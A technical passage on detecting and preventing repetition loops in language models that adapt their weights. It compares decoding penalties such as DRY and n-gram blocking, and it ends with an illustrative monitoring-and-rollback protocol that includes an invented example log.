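Exact matching also misses some loops. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes a loop in which the line number and the last word changed each time. A detector for exact token cycles missed it, but a search for repeated phrases caught it. According to *Circular Reasoning* (2026), reasoning models start repeating ideas before they repeat any words. The paper's early-warning method looks for this in the model's internal states. It is first calibrated on 50 normal outputs per model, and it ignores repeated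 numbers, which are often a legitimate part of a calculation.

Some programs monitor an answer as the model writes it. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checks a sliding window for three signs of a loop: few distinct tokens, text that compresses unusually well, and a long run of very confident predictions. If enough of these signs appear together and the repetition persists, the program removes the repeated text from the model's stored context. This cut the loop rate by over 90 percentage points on prompts designed to cause loops.

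An adapted model is more confident everywhere, so the confidence sign would need recalibrating. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues found that the entropy of an agent's actions starts to fall tens to hundreds of turns before the agent begins repeating them. This warning sign has the same problem, because entropy minimisation lowers entropy whether or not a loop is coming.

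### Blocking repetition during decoding

Decoding programs can suppress loops directly. A repetition penalty rescales the logits of tokens that have already appeared. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from those logits, and a frequency penalty subtracts more each time a token recurs. N-gram blocking forbids any token that would complete a sequence of n tokens already in the text.

*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) compared these measures on three models with up to 7 billion parameters. Without any of them, 12.4% of tokens extended a repeated run of at least four tokens. A presence penalty reduced this to 11.2%, a frequency penalty to 9.7%, a repetition penalty to 8.3% and n-gram blocking to 4.3%.

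Blocking does the most harm where repetition is correct, as in code, tables and lists. Suppose a model is listing a library's hours and has written "Monday: open at nine". Four-token blocking stops it from writing ": open at nine" again, so it may write "ten" for Tuesday even if the library opens at nine. N-gram blocking lowered a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy by more than ten points on both grade-school maths and a general knowledge test.

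Weidmann's own method, DRY, lowered the rate of repeated runs to 6.5% with no measurable loss on those tests. DRY penalises a token only if it would extend a match between the end of the text and an earlier passage. The penalty is $\lambda\beta^{\,n-L}$, where $n$ is the length of the match and $L$ is the length allowed. With $\lambda = 1$, $\beta = 2$ and $L = 3$, a match of 4 tokens lowers the next token's logit by 2, and a match of 10 lowers it by 128. Colons and line breaks interrupt a match, so Tuesday's entry matches only "open at", which is too short to be penalised.

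None of these measures changes the weights, and a fixed penalty works less well on a sharpened model. If the odds of staying in a loop are 9 to 1, subtracting 2 from the logit of the repeated token reduces them to 1.2 to 1. If adaptation has raised the odds to 729 to 1, the same penalty leaves them at 99 to 1.

A stronger repetition penalty can make the text look normal while the model keeps getting worse. Even with a penalty, the model in Luo and colleagues' experiment ended with a perplexity on human text 2.4 times that of the comparison. Test prompts should therefore run without penalties, even if users' answers are generated with them.

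### An example of a monitoring protocol

The following numbers are invented for illustration. An operator keeps 100 fixed test prompts typical of the intended use, 40 of them with checked answers, and some human-written text on the same subjects. An output counts as looping if more than half of its four-token sequences are repeats. The unmodified model loops on about 2 of the 100 prompts.

1. **Check after every 50 updates.** The adapted model answers all the prompts at temperature 1, with no penalties and a fixed length limit.
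2. **Warn at 5 looping answers.** Chance alone would produce this in about one check in 20, so the operator reads the answers and checks after every 10 updates.
3. **Roll back at 7 looping answers, or if the loss on human text rises by 0.1 nats.** Chance would produce 7 loops in only about one check in 250. The program stops updating and restores the original weights.
4. **Clear what the weights don't contain.** The program also deletes the optimiser's running averages and removes looping replies from open conversations.
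5. **Store the update count with every answer.** This shows which answers came from a damaged model.

The fourth step matters because looping text does harm even without an update. When Luo and colleagues had a model read such text, its loss on human text was 1.61 nats above normal while the looping text remained in context. For the fifth step, Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Update Counts*, recommend recording which updates preceded each answer, because two systems with the same total number of updates may have answered at different points.

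An invented log might look like this:

| Updates | Entropy (nats per token) | Repeated sequences | Looping answers | Loss on human text (nats) | Right answers out of 40 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 3% | 2 | 2.31 | 27 | Start |
| 50 | 0.48 | 4% | 2 | 2.30 | 29 | Continue |
| 100 | 0.37 | 5% | 3 | 2.31 | 29 | Continue |
| 150 | 0.29 | 8% | 5 | 2.34 | 29 | Warning |
| 160 | 0.26 | 11% | 6 | 2.37 | 29 | Warning |
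| 170 | 0.24 | 15% | 9 | 2.43 | 28 | Roll back |

Entropy falls at every check, so by the loss alone the model at update 170 is the best so far. The operator restores the original model instead of the version from update 100, because the three loops at update 100 might already be the start of the problem. At update 170, the model still gets 12 of the 40 checked questions wrong, probably with more confidence than at the start. Without the checked answers, the operator could not detect those errors from the log.
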